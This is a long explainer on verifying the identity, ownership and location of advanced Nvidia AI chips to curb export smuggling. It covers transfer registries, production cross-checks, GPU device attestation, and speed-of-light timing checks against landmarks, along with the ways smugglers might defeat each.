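SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* suggests combining die identifiers into "fingerprints" for boards and whole systems. For example, the fingerprint of a server with eight chips could be the hash of their identifiers in numerical order. Replacing any chip would change the fingerprint, even if the case and its serial number stayed the same.

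Honest mistakes add up along this chain. If each of the four links between the five parts is correct for 99.9 per cent of chips, all four are correct for about 99.6 per cent. In a list of 450,000 chips, around 1,800 would have at least one wrong link even if none were smuggled. Inspectors will need a way to correct these errors, and smugglers will claim that their missing chips are such errors.

### Repairs, replacements and scrap

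Suppose a server's board carrying chip 0417 fails in Penang, and a technician replaces it with one carrying chip 0533. The server's serial number doesn't change. If nobody logs the repair, an inspector who reads the chips will find 0533 where the log lists 0417. The log therefore has to follow the individual chip, treat boards and servers as containers, and record when each chip joins or leaves a board and when each board joins or leaves a server.

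A smuggler can also fake a repair. B could sell the working chip 0417 to a buyer in Shenzhen, put its label on a dead board, and send that board to Nvidia for a free replacement. The log would show an ordinary return, and B would have both a new chip and the money from the sale. A repair centre would discover the swap if it read the ECID, but a dead chip may not power up enough for that. The centre would then have to rely on the package code, which a forger could have copied, or examine the die in a laboratory.

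Returns are still a good opportunity for checks. One person involved in a large order told Grunewald and Aird that the only contact with Nvidia after the purchase was to replace broken chips. Nvidia could refuse to send a replacement until it had received the old chip and closed the old chip's entry in the log.

Scrapped chips are harder to verify because the evidence may be gone. Suppose B has 10,000 chips and 2 per cent normally fail each year. B should scrap about 200, and chance would typically move that number by about 14. The regulator should investigate if B reports 500, but a report of 230 is barely unusual, and B may have sold the extra 30. The log's rules could therefore require B to return each dead package or destroy it in front of an inspector. If many of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, Shavit would have the verifying government or international consortium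 investigate whether the owner is lying.

### Checks on the factory's list

A regulator also needs evidence that the factory listed every chip it made. One approach is to estimate production from the number of wafers. Suppose TSMC starts 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each. If 80 per cent of the 600,000 dies work, and 95 per cent of those survive packaging, the list should contain 456,000 chips. (These numbers are invented.)

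Shavit thinks it may be fairly straightforward to determine the total number of advanced chips by monitoring production lines, for instance with continuous video of key machines. Wafers are easier to count than working chips, although some wafers are for experiments and factories split others from their lots for rework. Uncertainty about yield, the share of chips that work, causes a larger error. If a factory made 570,000 chips before testing, an outsider who knew only that the yield was between 75 and 85 per cent would accept any total from 427,500 to 484,500, so an insider could leave out 20,000 working chips without the total looking wrong.

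The regulator can avoid estimating yield by asking the factory to account for every position on every wafer. Suppose an employee records 20,000 working dies as rejects and takes them. The factory's records now list 140,000 rejects, and one in seven is missing. If the regulator asks to see 30 rejects chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (6/7)<sup>30</sup>, or about 99 per cent. The factory would have to keep its rejects until after the check and record any partly defective dies that it sold in cheaper products.

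Memory provides a more independent check because other companies make it. If each chip needs five stacks of memory, the 480,000 packages that the factory starts will use 2.4 million stacks, including those lost in the 24,000 packages that fail. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung could report their deliveries to the regulator. If they delivered 2.6 million stacks, the difference would be enough for another 40,000 packages. But the packaging firm may have built up a reserve, so the regulator would have to count the stock. It would also have to separate out deliveries for other companies' chips and allow for differences in how many stacks each model uses.

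The regulator could make a similar comparison with packaging output, since each package needs one substrate. Published packaging capacity is a poor proxy for output, because lines serve several customers and sometimes stand idle. TSMC also does some of the packaging itself, so its wafer and packaging records may contain the same false number. Records from the substrate supplier would be better evidence.

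### Where two earlier registries begin

Shavit's chip-owner directory and Grunewald and Aird's registry would both list individual chips, but they start at different points. Shavit would follow wafers and dies from the foundry and enter each chip in the directory when it reached its final owner. Grunewald and Aird, whose proposal the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in 2023, would start with exports. Anyone who exported or re-exported advanced chips, or transferred them within a foreign country, would give BIS their serial numbers "or other more secure forms of device ID", along with the models, the end user and the facility.

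The export registry would be much easier to set up. The United States required similar reporting for powerful computers in the 1990s, and large sellers already track their products with software. Grunewald and Aird expected each exporting company to need about one full-time employee for the work. They estimated that the government would spend $10 million to $12 million a year, including the cost of random inspections.

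They acknowledged that exporters might fail to report sales or give false information, so they considered random inspections necessary. They calculated that if BIS checked 500 out of a million registered chips, it could be 90 per cent confident that fewer than 10,000 had been smuggled. About 230 checks would be enough for that level of confidence. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, a random sample of 230 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 has a chance of over 99 per cent.

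However, a company that bought chips in the United States and exported them as generic computer parts would never have reported them, so BIS could inspect every chip in the registry without noticing the export. Under Shavit's scheme, the directory would list the American buyer as the chips' owner before the chips left the country.

Shavit's scheme works less well for old chips. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to locate many of them. Cankaya's proposal could help, because TSMC can commit to past production as well as future batches. A regulator could then know how many old chips to look for, though it would need sales records to learn who bought them.

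## How device attestation proves which chip is answering

Anyone can copy an identifier that a chip gives out, and these identifiers are easy to collect. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), researchers at Lava scanned the internet between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers whose monitoring software showed details of their graphics processing units (GPUs) to anyone who asked. The exposed GPUs included Nvidia's H100, H200 and B300 AI chips, and the researchers could read a unique identifier for each of more than 12,000 GPUs.

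Device attestation avoids this weakness because the chip has to answer a fresh challenge with its secret key, which the factory's records can link to the identifier in the die.

Nvidia developed attestation for confidential computing, which lets customers process private data on somebody else's server without the server's owner being able to read it. Before sending any data, these customers want to know that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. In a transfer log, the same exchange would be used mainly to identify which chip is answering.

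### One exchange with chip 0417

Suppose chip 0417 is an H100 in distributor B's warehouse and the log operator wants to check it. The operator's computer acts as the verifier.

1. The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server that contains the chip.
2. The chip measures its own state. A measurement is typically a hash of some firmware or settings.
3. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
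4. The verifier checks the signature and makes sure that the report contains the right nonce.
5. It follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate.
6. It asks Nvidia's revocation service whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of those certificates.
7. It compares the measurements with the values Nvidia has published for genuine firmware.

The nonce prevents B from reusing an old answer. Without it, B could record the chip's answer in March, sell the chip in April and replay the recording in May. With a 256-bit nonce, B would need 2<sup>256</sup> recordings to be ready for every possible challenge.

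The certificates tie the key to an Nvidia chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes a chain of five certificates. The first is Nvidia's root certificate. The next three are for the chip model, the provisioner that certifies individual chips, and the chip itself. The chip's certificate covers its device identity key, which the chip uses to sign the fifth certificate, for its attestation key. The chip supplies the last two certificates, and Nvidia's driver software supplies the others. B can't substitute a home-made chain because the verifier already knows Nvidia's root certificate.

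The chip derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware. A firmware update can therefore change the attestation key, but the device identity key stays the same. The log should identify the chip by its device identity key, or a routine update would make the same chip look like a different one.

The revocation check matters if somebody steals a key and Nvidia withdraws the key's certificate. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* explains that the verifier sends a nonce with this query too, so B can't intercept the query and replay a favourable reply from before the theft.

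### Reference manifests and Nvidia's verification service

The verifier needs the correct values to judge the measurements. Nvidia generates these values whenever it builds a new version of its driver or of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, and publishes them in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the manifest service, the manifests cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the GPU's state at start-up and while running, and the low-level code that the driver loads onto it.

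The verifier needs one manifest for the driver and another for the VBIOS. For example, a page on the IETF wiki lists a manifest for driver version 535.104.05 on the GH100, the processor in the H100. The verifier fetches the manifests that match the GPU's software versions, checks Nvidia's signatures on them and compares the values one by one.

The operator can run these checks on its own computer with Nvidia's software, or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service that does the comparison and returns a signed result. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud service. A signed result is convenient for a log because auditors can check it later. But Nvidia would then learn about every handover, including resales between other companies. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service says Nvidia collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique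 identity, and deletes them when it no longer needs them.

The result has separate findings for the nonce, the signature, the certificates and the measurements. It also shows whether the GPU's debugging functions, which can give someone unusual access to the chip, are on. For a transfer log, the most important field is the GPU's unique identity. An overall pass means only that a genuine GPU answered, and B could have obtained that pass from chip 0533, so the operator has to check that the identity in the result belongs to chip 0417 on the factory's list.

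### Which chip generations can answer

Attestation became practical with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The earlier Ampere generation had only a proof of concept, according to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* Nvidia's *Releases* dates the cloud service's H100 support to July 2023 and its support for the next generation, Blackwell, to January 2025. In Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, checking a single Blackwell GPU takes the same steps and gives the same kind of result as on Hopper. Nvidia also offers attestation on Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*.

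| Generation | Example | Signed answer from the GPU | Attestation in Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Proof of concept only | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes, with cloud checks since July 2023 | No, although the software monitors these chips |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes, with cloud checks since January 2025 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | NVL72 rack | Yes | Yes |

The last column comes from Nvidia's announcement of the monitoring software. Operators can still check H100s, but only with Nvidia's separate attestation tools. Nvidia does not always update its documents together. *GPU Claims*, for example, still describes a check that accepts only Ampere and Hopper, although the service has accepted Blackwell since 2025.

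Some Hopper chips may also need new firmware first. Nvidia lists minimum firmware versions for using confidential computing on the H100, the H200, and the two chips it made for the Chinese market, the H20 and H800. Using confidential computing to test only a few of the chips in a server would be hard, because Nvidia requires all the GPUs in a machine to have the same configuration.

For A100s and older chips, a log would have to rely on the identifier in the die, the label and physical inspection. Many useful chips therefore lack a strong identity check, though this will matter less as they age.

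### Signed answers at handover

When server maker A delivers chip 0417 to B, A can get a signed answer from the chip before packing the server, and B can get another after unpacking it. Each can attach its answer to its half of the log entry. The operator then has evidence that the listed chip was working and reachable at both ends of the delivery.

The operator can tie each answer to the transfer by calculating the nonce from three things:

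nonce = H(r ‖ root ‖ entry)

Here r is a fresh random number, root is the root hash in the log's latest cosigned tree head, and entry is the text of the proposed transfer. An auditor can recompute the nonce to see which transfer the answer belongs to. The root also sets the earliest time the chip could have answered, because it depends on other companies' entries, which nobody could have known in advance. If the operator used the 09:00 tree head and the answer is in the 10:00 tree, the chip must have signed between those times. The chip signs only the nonce, so its signature is not evidence that the sale is genuine.

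A copied label fails this test because it has no key, and dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case would fail too. If A sent a genuine H100 from another server, it would produce a valid signature with the wrong identity. The test also protects honest companies, because B can refuse to sign for a chip that doesn't respond, and A can later prove that a working chip reached B.

The main cost of attestation is labour, because a chip can respond only when it is installed in a working machine. Loose boards, like the 300 that Hao Global ordered from Lenovo, would need a test bench. If a technician spent 20 minutes unpacking, starting and repacking each server, checking the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case would take about 43 hours. That labour is affordable for equipment worth millions of dollars, but a distributor that stores sealed crates for two days will not want to open them.

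The log could therefore let a distributor pass on a sealed crate without an answer, and require one within 30 days of the crate's arrival at the data centre. Until then, the distributor would remain responsible for the chips. Nvidia is also working on "out-of-band" attestation, according to a talk description from the CC Summit (2026). This usually means contacting a device through a server's management controller instead of its main operating system, which could make checks less disruptive. According to the same description, attesting the dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches in a Vera Rubin rack as a single system is a challenge.

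### A server in which seven of eight chips answer

Suppose A sells B a server with eight H100s. The factory's list contains a device identity key for each chip. When B starts the server, seven chips give valid answers and the eighth gives none.

Nvidia's cloud service returns a result for each GPU and an overall result, but it checks only the evidence that B submits. If B sends seven good reports, the overall result could be a pass, because the reports don't show that the server should contain eight chips. To notice that a chip is missing, the operator has to compare the seven identities with the eight on its list.

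The log can then transfer seven chips to B and leave the eighth with A, which gives A a reason to find out what happened to it. The chip may have failed in transit or lost its connection to the board, or somebody may have swapped it for a dead one, as in a faked repair. Any of these would explain the missing answer, so A should return the part to Nvidia for examination.

A chip that responds but fails attestation needs different treatment from one that doesn't respond. Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently turn off faulty memory channels in some Hopper GPUs, which then continue to work normally. The repair changes their measurements, and Nvidia warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so the GPUs can fail attestation. The signature and certificates should still show which chip answered, so the operator could accept the transfer and ask B to update the driver and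 repeat the test. If the log stored only "pass" or "fail", this repaired chip would look the same as one that had disappeared.

The regulator should expect occasional failures in large deliveries. If 1 per cent of honest chips don't answer on arrival, a server with eight chips has a 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or nearly 8 per cent, chance of having at least one silent chip. Among the 800 chips in 100 such servers, the regulator should expect about eight silent ones, typically give or take about three. If all 100 servers had one silent chip each, an inspector should visit A.

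### What a valid answer leaves open

Nvidia describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. Nvidia does not claim that attestation proves who owns a chip, and *GPU Claims* lists no owner or location. When B sells chip 0417, its key stays inside, so the chip will answer the same way for its next owner. The log's only evidence of who holds the chip is the signatures of A and B.

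The chip can also answer from another country. If B has sold it to a company in Shenzhen, B can forward the nonce there over the internet and send the answer back. The false sale to shell company D would therefore pass the check. D signs for the chip in Penang, the real chip answers from Shenzhen, and the log entry looks more convincing than it would without attestation. In the Taiwanese case, too, the first 66 servers could have given valid answers from China if the customers there cooperated.

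An inspector who visits the site can prevent forwarding by connecting their own computer to the server and cutting its other network connections. The answer then has to come from that server. But it only proves that the chip was there when it answered, and B can still ship the server elsewhere after the inspector leaves.

Attestation also provides no information about chips that nobody challenges. A customs officer has no reason to send a nonce to a board in a shipment declared as "generic computer parts". If an officer did test such a board and found a chip with a valid Nvidia certificate but no entry on the factory's list, that would be direct evidence that the list was incomplete. But even if all 450,000 chips on a list give valid answers, another 20,000 unlisted chips could exist elsewhere.

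### When the adversary owns the hardware

Attestation depends on the key staying inside the chip. A cloud customer mostly worries about a dishonest server owner, and researchers often assume limits on what that owner can do. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a method for proving properties of AI models, treats the H100 hardware as trusted and excludes physical attacks and swapped GPUs. These assumptions suit a transfer log poorly, because a smuggler owns the chip, can take it to a laboratory, and has a reason to swap it.

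According to SecurityWeek, researchers have shown that someone with physical access can sometimes obtain attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors, which also undermines Nvidia's GPU attestation when it relies on those processors. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to resist such physical attacks, and Intel (2025) repeated this after the most recent attack.

The result concerns keys in the server processors, not the key in the GPU, so it doesn't show that anyone can extract chip 0417's key. But it is a reason not to treat any attestation key as unbreakable. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, concludes that AMD's attestation key is exactly as strong as the hardware and firmware around it, and the same reasoning applies to Nvidia's key.

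If somebody extracted the key of chip 0417, an ordinary computer in Penang could answer for it while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler with 1,000 chips would need to extract 1,000 keys, unless a design flaw exposed many at once. Nvidia could revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after learning of the theft. An inspector on site could also ask the machine to do a large calculation at the speed of an H100, since an ordinary computer with a stolen key would be far too slow.

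### Nvidia as the root of trust

Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values, runs the revocation service and writes the verification software. Anyone who controlled its signing keys could certify a key that isn't in any chip, and this imaginary chip would pass every check. Nvidia says it destroys all other copies of each H100's private key, but outsiders can't confirm this from a signature.

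How much this matters depends on who uses the log. BIS can investigate Nvidia and punish it for lying, and Nvidia would gain little from inventing chips. The problem would be more serious for a treaty between the United States and China, because China is unlikely to accept an American company's word about which chips exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for verification that uses features built into chips.

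An independent verifier could remove part of this dependence fairly cheaply. Nvidia's certificates and manifests are on public websites, so the verifier could keep dated copies and do the comparisons with its own software. It would also need a list of device identity keys from the time of manufacture, so nobody could add a nonexistent chip later. Nvidia could put its certificates and manifests in a Merkle log, which would let verifiers detect whether it had given them different versions. They would still have to ask Nvidia about revocation.

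Buying a verification service from another company doesn't solve the problem by itself. Intel describes its own Trust Authority and Nvidia's cloud service as two independent verifiers, but in Intel's design, Nvidia's service still checks the GPU against Nvidia's reference values.

The hardware is much harder to verify than the certificates. A verifier would want evidence that the chip contains no hidden circuit for leaking its key or signing false reports. Baker and colleagues call for methods to scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the design, and for "red teams" of experts who try to defeat the system. They also want open, heavily vetted designs for security features, which chip companies would then have to adopt. They expect people will probably be able to get around on-chip verification until this research has made substantial progress. Insecure chips already in use may need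 replacing.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest a scheme that relies less on the chip's maker. Governments would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, verified by both sides, to process the sensitive results. Harack and colleagues think countries could use this scheme to verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort. But the equipment would have to be in the same building as the chips, so it couldn't identify a chip in a warehouse or follow one through customs.

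## How location verification limits where a chip can be

Location verification means any check that limits where a chip can be. Most current proposals use landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places that send challenges to a chip and time its replies. B can forward a challenge to a chip in Shenzhen and return a genuine answer, but the extra journey takes time, so a landmark can use the reply time to limit how far away the chip can be.

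### The timing bound

Suppose a landmark sends chip 0417 a fresh nonce and receives the signed answer after a time t. The signal has travelled to the chip and back, so it has covered twice the distance d between them. It can't have travelled faster than light, whose speed is c, so 2d can't be more than c × t. Dividing by two gives the bound:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows the chip to be another 150 kilometres away.

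A landmark in Kuala Lumpur would be about 1,870 kilometres from the coast of Hainan, the nearest part of China apart from the small islands and reefs that China occupies in the South China Sea. Light would take about 12.5 milliseconds to travel there and back. If the signed reply arrives sooner than that, the chip was not in Hainan or anywhere farther away in China when it sent the reply.

A chip at its declared location should meet this limit. IETF's *geoAR* (2026), a draft specification for proving where devices are, gives the speed of light in a typical optical fibre as 200,000 kilometres per second, about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For a data centre in Johor, 300 kilometres from the landmark, a round trip through a straight cable would take three milliseconds. That leaves more than nine milliseconds for detours, network equipment and the signing itself. Counting signing time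 as travel time is safe because it only makes the circle larger.

| Signed reply arrives after | Greatest distance from Kuala Lumpur | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 450 km | Peninsular Malaysia, Singapore, or nearby parts of Sumatra and Thailand |
| 12.5 ms | About 1,870 km | Much of Southeast Asia, but not Hainan or the Chinese mainland |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Southern China too, including Shenzhen |
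| 40 ms | 6,000 km | Anywhere in China |

The verifier could use the speed of light in fibre instead, which would raise the limit for Hainan to 18.7 milliseconds and let more chips at their declared locations pass. But radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at almost the full speed of light, so a smuggler with such a link could make a chip in Hainan reply within the higher limit.

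Each additional landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. Near a border, the circles have to be very small. Taiwan's main island is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the closest point, and light can make the round trip in under 0.9 milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chip users near such borders may need unusually accurate checks. A landmark in the same building could provide that accuracy, but only if the chip can sign fast enough.

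### Slow replies and fast private cables

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the network may be congested, the internet provider may send domestic traffic through another country, or the server may be busy. The owner can also add delay on purpose. If chip 0417 takes 40 milliseconds to answer, it could be in Beijing or in the building next to the landmark.

Landmarks can remove some of the noise by repeating the measurement. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan for delay-based checks, suggests making about 20 attempts in a row and using only the fastest. This is sound because congestion can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The plan also suggests comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

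*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that a change in response time can be informative. If a chip has responded in four milliseconds for a year and suddenly takes 30, somebody may have moved it. The data centre may instead have changed its internet provider, so the regulator should ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

IAPS warns that smugglers could use dark fibre, which is spare cable that a company can rent for its own traffic. Signals on a direct private cable avoid the detours and queues of the public internet, so they arrive sooner than expected. This can defeat a limit based on normal internet speeds, like the one in the implementation plan, but not the looser bound above, because no signal travels faster than light. The plan's limit is a curve that covers about 95 per cent of the times measured for messages between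 landmarks. Suppose that curve suggests that a reply after 20 milliseconds comes from within 1,200 kilometres. A chip in Hainan with a straight private cable to Kuala Lumpur could reply in 18.7 milliseconds and appear to be in the permitted area.

The regulator therefore has to choose between a strict limit that some chips in permitted locations will fail to meet and a realistic one that a well-funded smuggler might beat. It could use the realistic limit for routine checks and the strict one for large clusters. Most smugglers could not afford a private cable across the South China Sea, though a government might.

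*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that landmarks can also be a weak point. Somebody who controls a landmark can report a falsely short delay. The regulator can reduce this risk by requiring consistent results from several landmarks with different operators.

### Why the chip has to sign

Without a signature, a fast reply would show only that some computer is near the landmark. B could ship chip 0417 to Shenzhen and leave another computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the pings. The attestation key prevents this because only the chip can sign the fresh nonce. If the chip is in Shenzhen, the nonce has to travel 2,540 kilometres to reach it and the signature has to travel back, which takes at least 17 milliseconds by any route.

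If B extracted the key, the cheap computer could sign too, and every reply would arrive on time. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia's confidential computing isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract keys. They propose identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In their method, many parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a random seed that changes the race, so B can't replay an old result. Before selling each chip, the manufacturer has to run the race on it with many seeds and record the results.

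Tee and Happel tested chip fingerprints on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time. A national registry would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips. Tee and Happel also haven't yet tested whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport or at different temperatures.

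Timing is a bigger problem for this method. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so the landmark would have to subtract the expected running time and treat the rest as travel time. If B sped up the calculation by just 1 per cent, perhaps by overclocking the chip, B would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 4,000 kilometres of distance. Fingerprints may be useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection, but they are far too slow at present to replace the key in a timing check.

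### Tests on real machines

Researchers have used delays to locate ordinary internet servers for years. According to the implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study in Europe was accurate to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and one in the United States did about as well using 450. The US study, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), reached that accuracy across a large fraction of the area it covered, using a method designed to tolerate some dishonest participants.

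Fewer tests have used AI chips. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s, with rented Google cloud servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype rudimentary, and neither account states how accurate it was.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives more detail about machines rented from cloud providers. The first attempt to locate one, in Sofia, used 30 landmarks, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. Timing alone placed the machine only on a continental scale. It ruled out nine false locations around the world but not Reykjavik, which Alpay and Alpay rejected using other evidence about the machine's network connection.

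Alpay and Alpay then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, which gave them landmarks much closer to the machines. With 168 usable probes, they placed a machine with a B200 chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 kilometres at the speed of light in fibre, or 118 kilometres under the strict bound. For an older V100, the nearest usable landmark was farther away, and the result was accurate only to 270 kilometres. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations.

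One other probe had to be discarded because it reported a reply in under a millisecond although its registered location was far away. A regulator can't rely on landmarks unless someone has checked their positions.

The chips did not sign the timed replies in these tests. For the B200, the probes timed a connection to an open port on the server, so they located the server's network connection and not the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that their timing fingerprint of the GPU prevents a relay from answering in the GPU's place, but they measured the fingerprint separately from the network delay. The results are good evidence that nearby landmarks can locate a cooperative machine, but they don't show how quickly a GPU can sign or how well the method works against a smuggler.

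### Satellites, network addresses and visits

Satellite positioning is much more precise, but it depends on the device reporting its own position honestly. IAPS compares the remote methods:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals |
| Phone masts, Wi-Fi and network addresses | 50 to 500 metres in good conditions | The owner can alter or reroute what the verifier sees |
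| Timed replies | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | The method needs secure landmarks near the chip |

Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. A network address is easy to check, but B can route traffic from Shenzhen through a computer in Penang and appear to be in Malaysia. This fails against a timing check because the detour delays the reply.

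A visit establishes a chip's exact location that day, even if the chip is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald consider visits effective but too expensive for routine use. One cheaper alternative is a live video tour in which an auditor tells staff which rack to open, although a company might fake the video with AI. The auditor can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code.

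A regulator could also make random return requests. It would name a chip, and the holder would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This should rarely disrupt a data centre, since operators already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips, they replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. However, a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might bring back one chip in time. Returning 50 at once without anyone noticing would be much harder.

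Timing checks cost little by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They propose using timing for continuous checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. But a chip has to be installed and connected before it can respond, so timing can't detect a diversion from a warehouse or during shipping until the chip fails to come online.

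### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, estimates where chips are. It uses an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent is open source and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service without changing anything on the GPU. TRT World reported before the release that the software would estimate location from delays in communication with servers run by Nvidia.

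Nvidia designed the service to help customers monitor their equipment. Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* describes a near real-time view of all enrolled machines, so a server without the agent doesn't appear. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

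Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing were all still unknown, so the announcement doesn't mean that every neocloud has had to comply since that day. Nvidia also hasn't explained how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid. Nvidia's servers should measure the delay, because a dishonest customer could alter the result if the customer's agent measured it.

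Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is probably a small share of all chips shipped, though nobody can calculate it without a total. In November 2025, the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to each of two Gulf companies, and those two approvals alone could add up to 70,000 chips (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The 100,000 figure is also below Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024.

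The covered chips are also unlikely to be a representative sample, since companies with nothing to hide have less reason to refuse the software. The new requirement for neoclouds will reach some reluctant companies, but not a trading firm that keeps servers in a warehouse. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China. He placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The requirement may not reach buyers that far removed from Nvidia.

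### When a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler doesn't need to get around the timing bound if a chip can stop responding without consequences. B can block the landmark's messages with a firewall, or the buyer in Shenzhen can keep the chip off the public internet. But chips that haven't been smuggled also stop responding, because of repairs, power cuts, network faults or a move to another building.

Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 chips, of which 1 per cent have been diverted and never answer. Of the other 9,900, 2 per cent are offline at any given check. (These rates are invented.) The regulator will find 100 diverted chips and 198 honest ones silent, so the probability that a silent chip has been diverted is:

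100 / (100 + 198) ≈ 34 per cent

A missed check justifies asking questions, but it is weak grounds for punishing anyone, since about two-thirds of the chips that miss one have not been diverted. If the regulator checks again and the misses are independent, only about four of these undiverted chips will miss both checks. The probability that a chip that has missed twice was diverted is then 100 / 104, or about 96 per cent.

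Misses may well not be independent, because a broken server that misses a check on Monday will probably miss Tuesday's too. If half of the 198 honest chips are still offline at the second check, 99 of them will miss both, and the probability is only about 50 per cent. Checks a month apart are more informative than checks an hour apart because most faults will have been fixed by the second check. Chips in one building also fail together, so 500 going silent at once count as one event rather than 500 separate pieces of evidence.

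The probability that a chip has been diverted also depends on how common smuggling is. If only 0.1 per cent of chips have been diverted, the probability is about 5 per cent after one miss and about 71 per cent after two independent misses. A regulator that assumes too high a rate could accuse many honest owners.

Because silence alone can't settle the matter, the rules should say in advance what the holder has to do about it. A reasonable procedure might be:

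1. After the first miss, the landmark repeats the check over several days and notifies the holder.
2. If the chip is still silent after a week, the holder must log a reason and a date by which it will be back online.
3. After 30 days, the holder must show the chip to an inspector or return it for examination, even if it is broken.
4. If the holder refuses or can't produce the chip, Nvidia stops further deliveries and the regulator opens an investigation.

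The third step separates broken chips from missing ones. The holder should also report planned downtime and storage in advance, so the regulator can focus on unexplained silence. Inspectors should visit large groups of silent chips sooner, because a smuggler could move a whole data centre's servers in 30 days.

Nvidia has already imposed a similar penalty on one company. The Korea Times reports that Huang told the Senate Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Nvidia could stop selling to the company without such proof because the blocked inspections were themselves a reason to stop.

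### Objections to location checks

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that mandatory location checks could make chips less secure. Attackers might use a flaw in the checks to find or disable chips in military or other sensitive systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* replies that timing checks use security features that modern chips already have. A timing check also doesn't require a way to switch the chip off.

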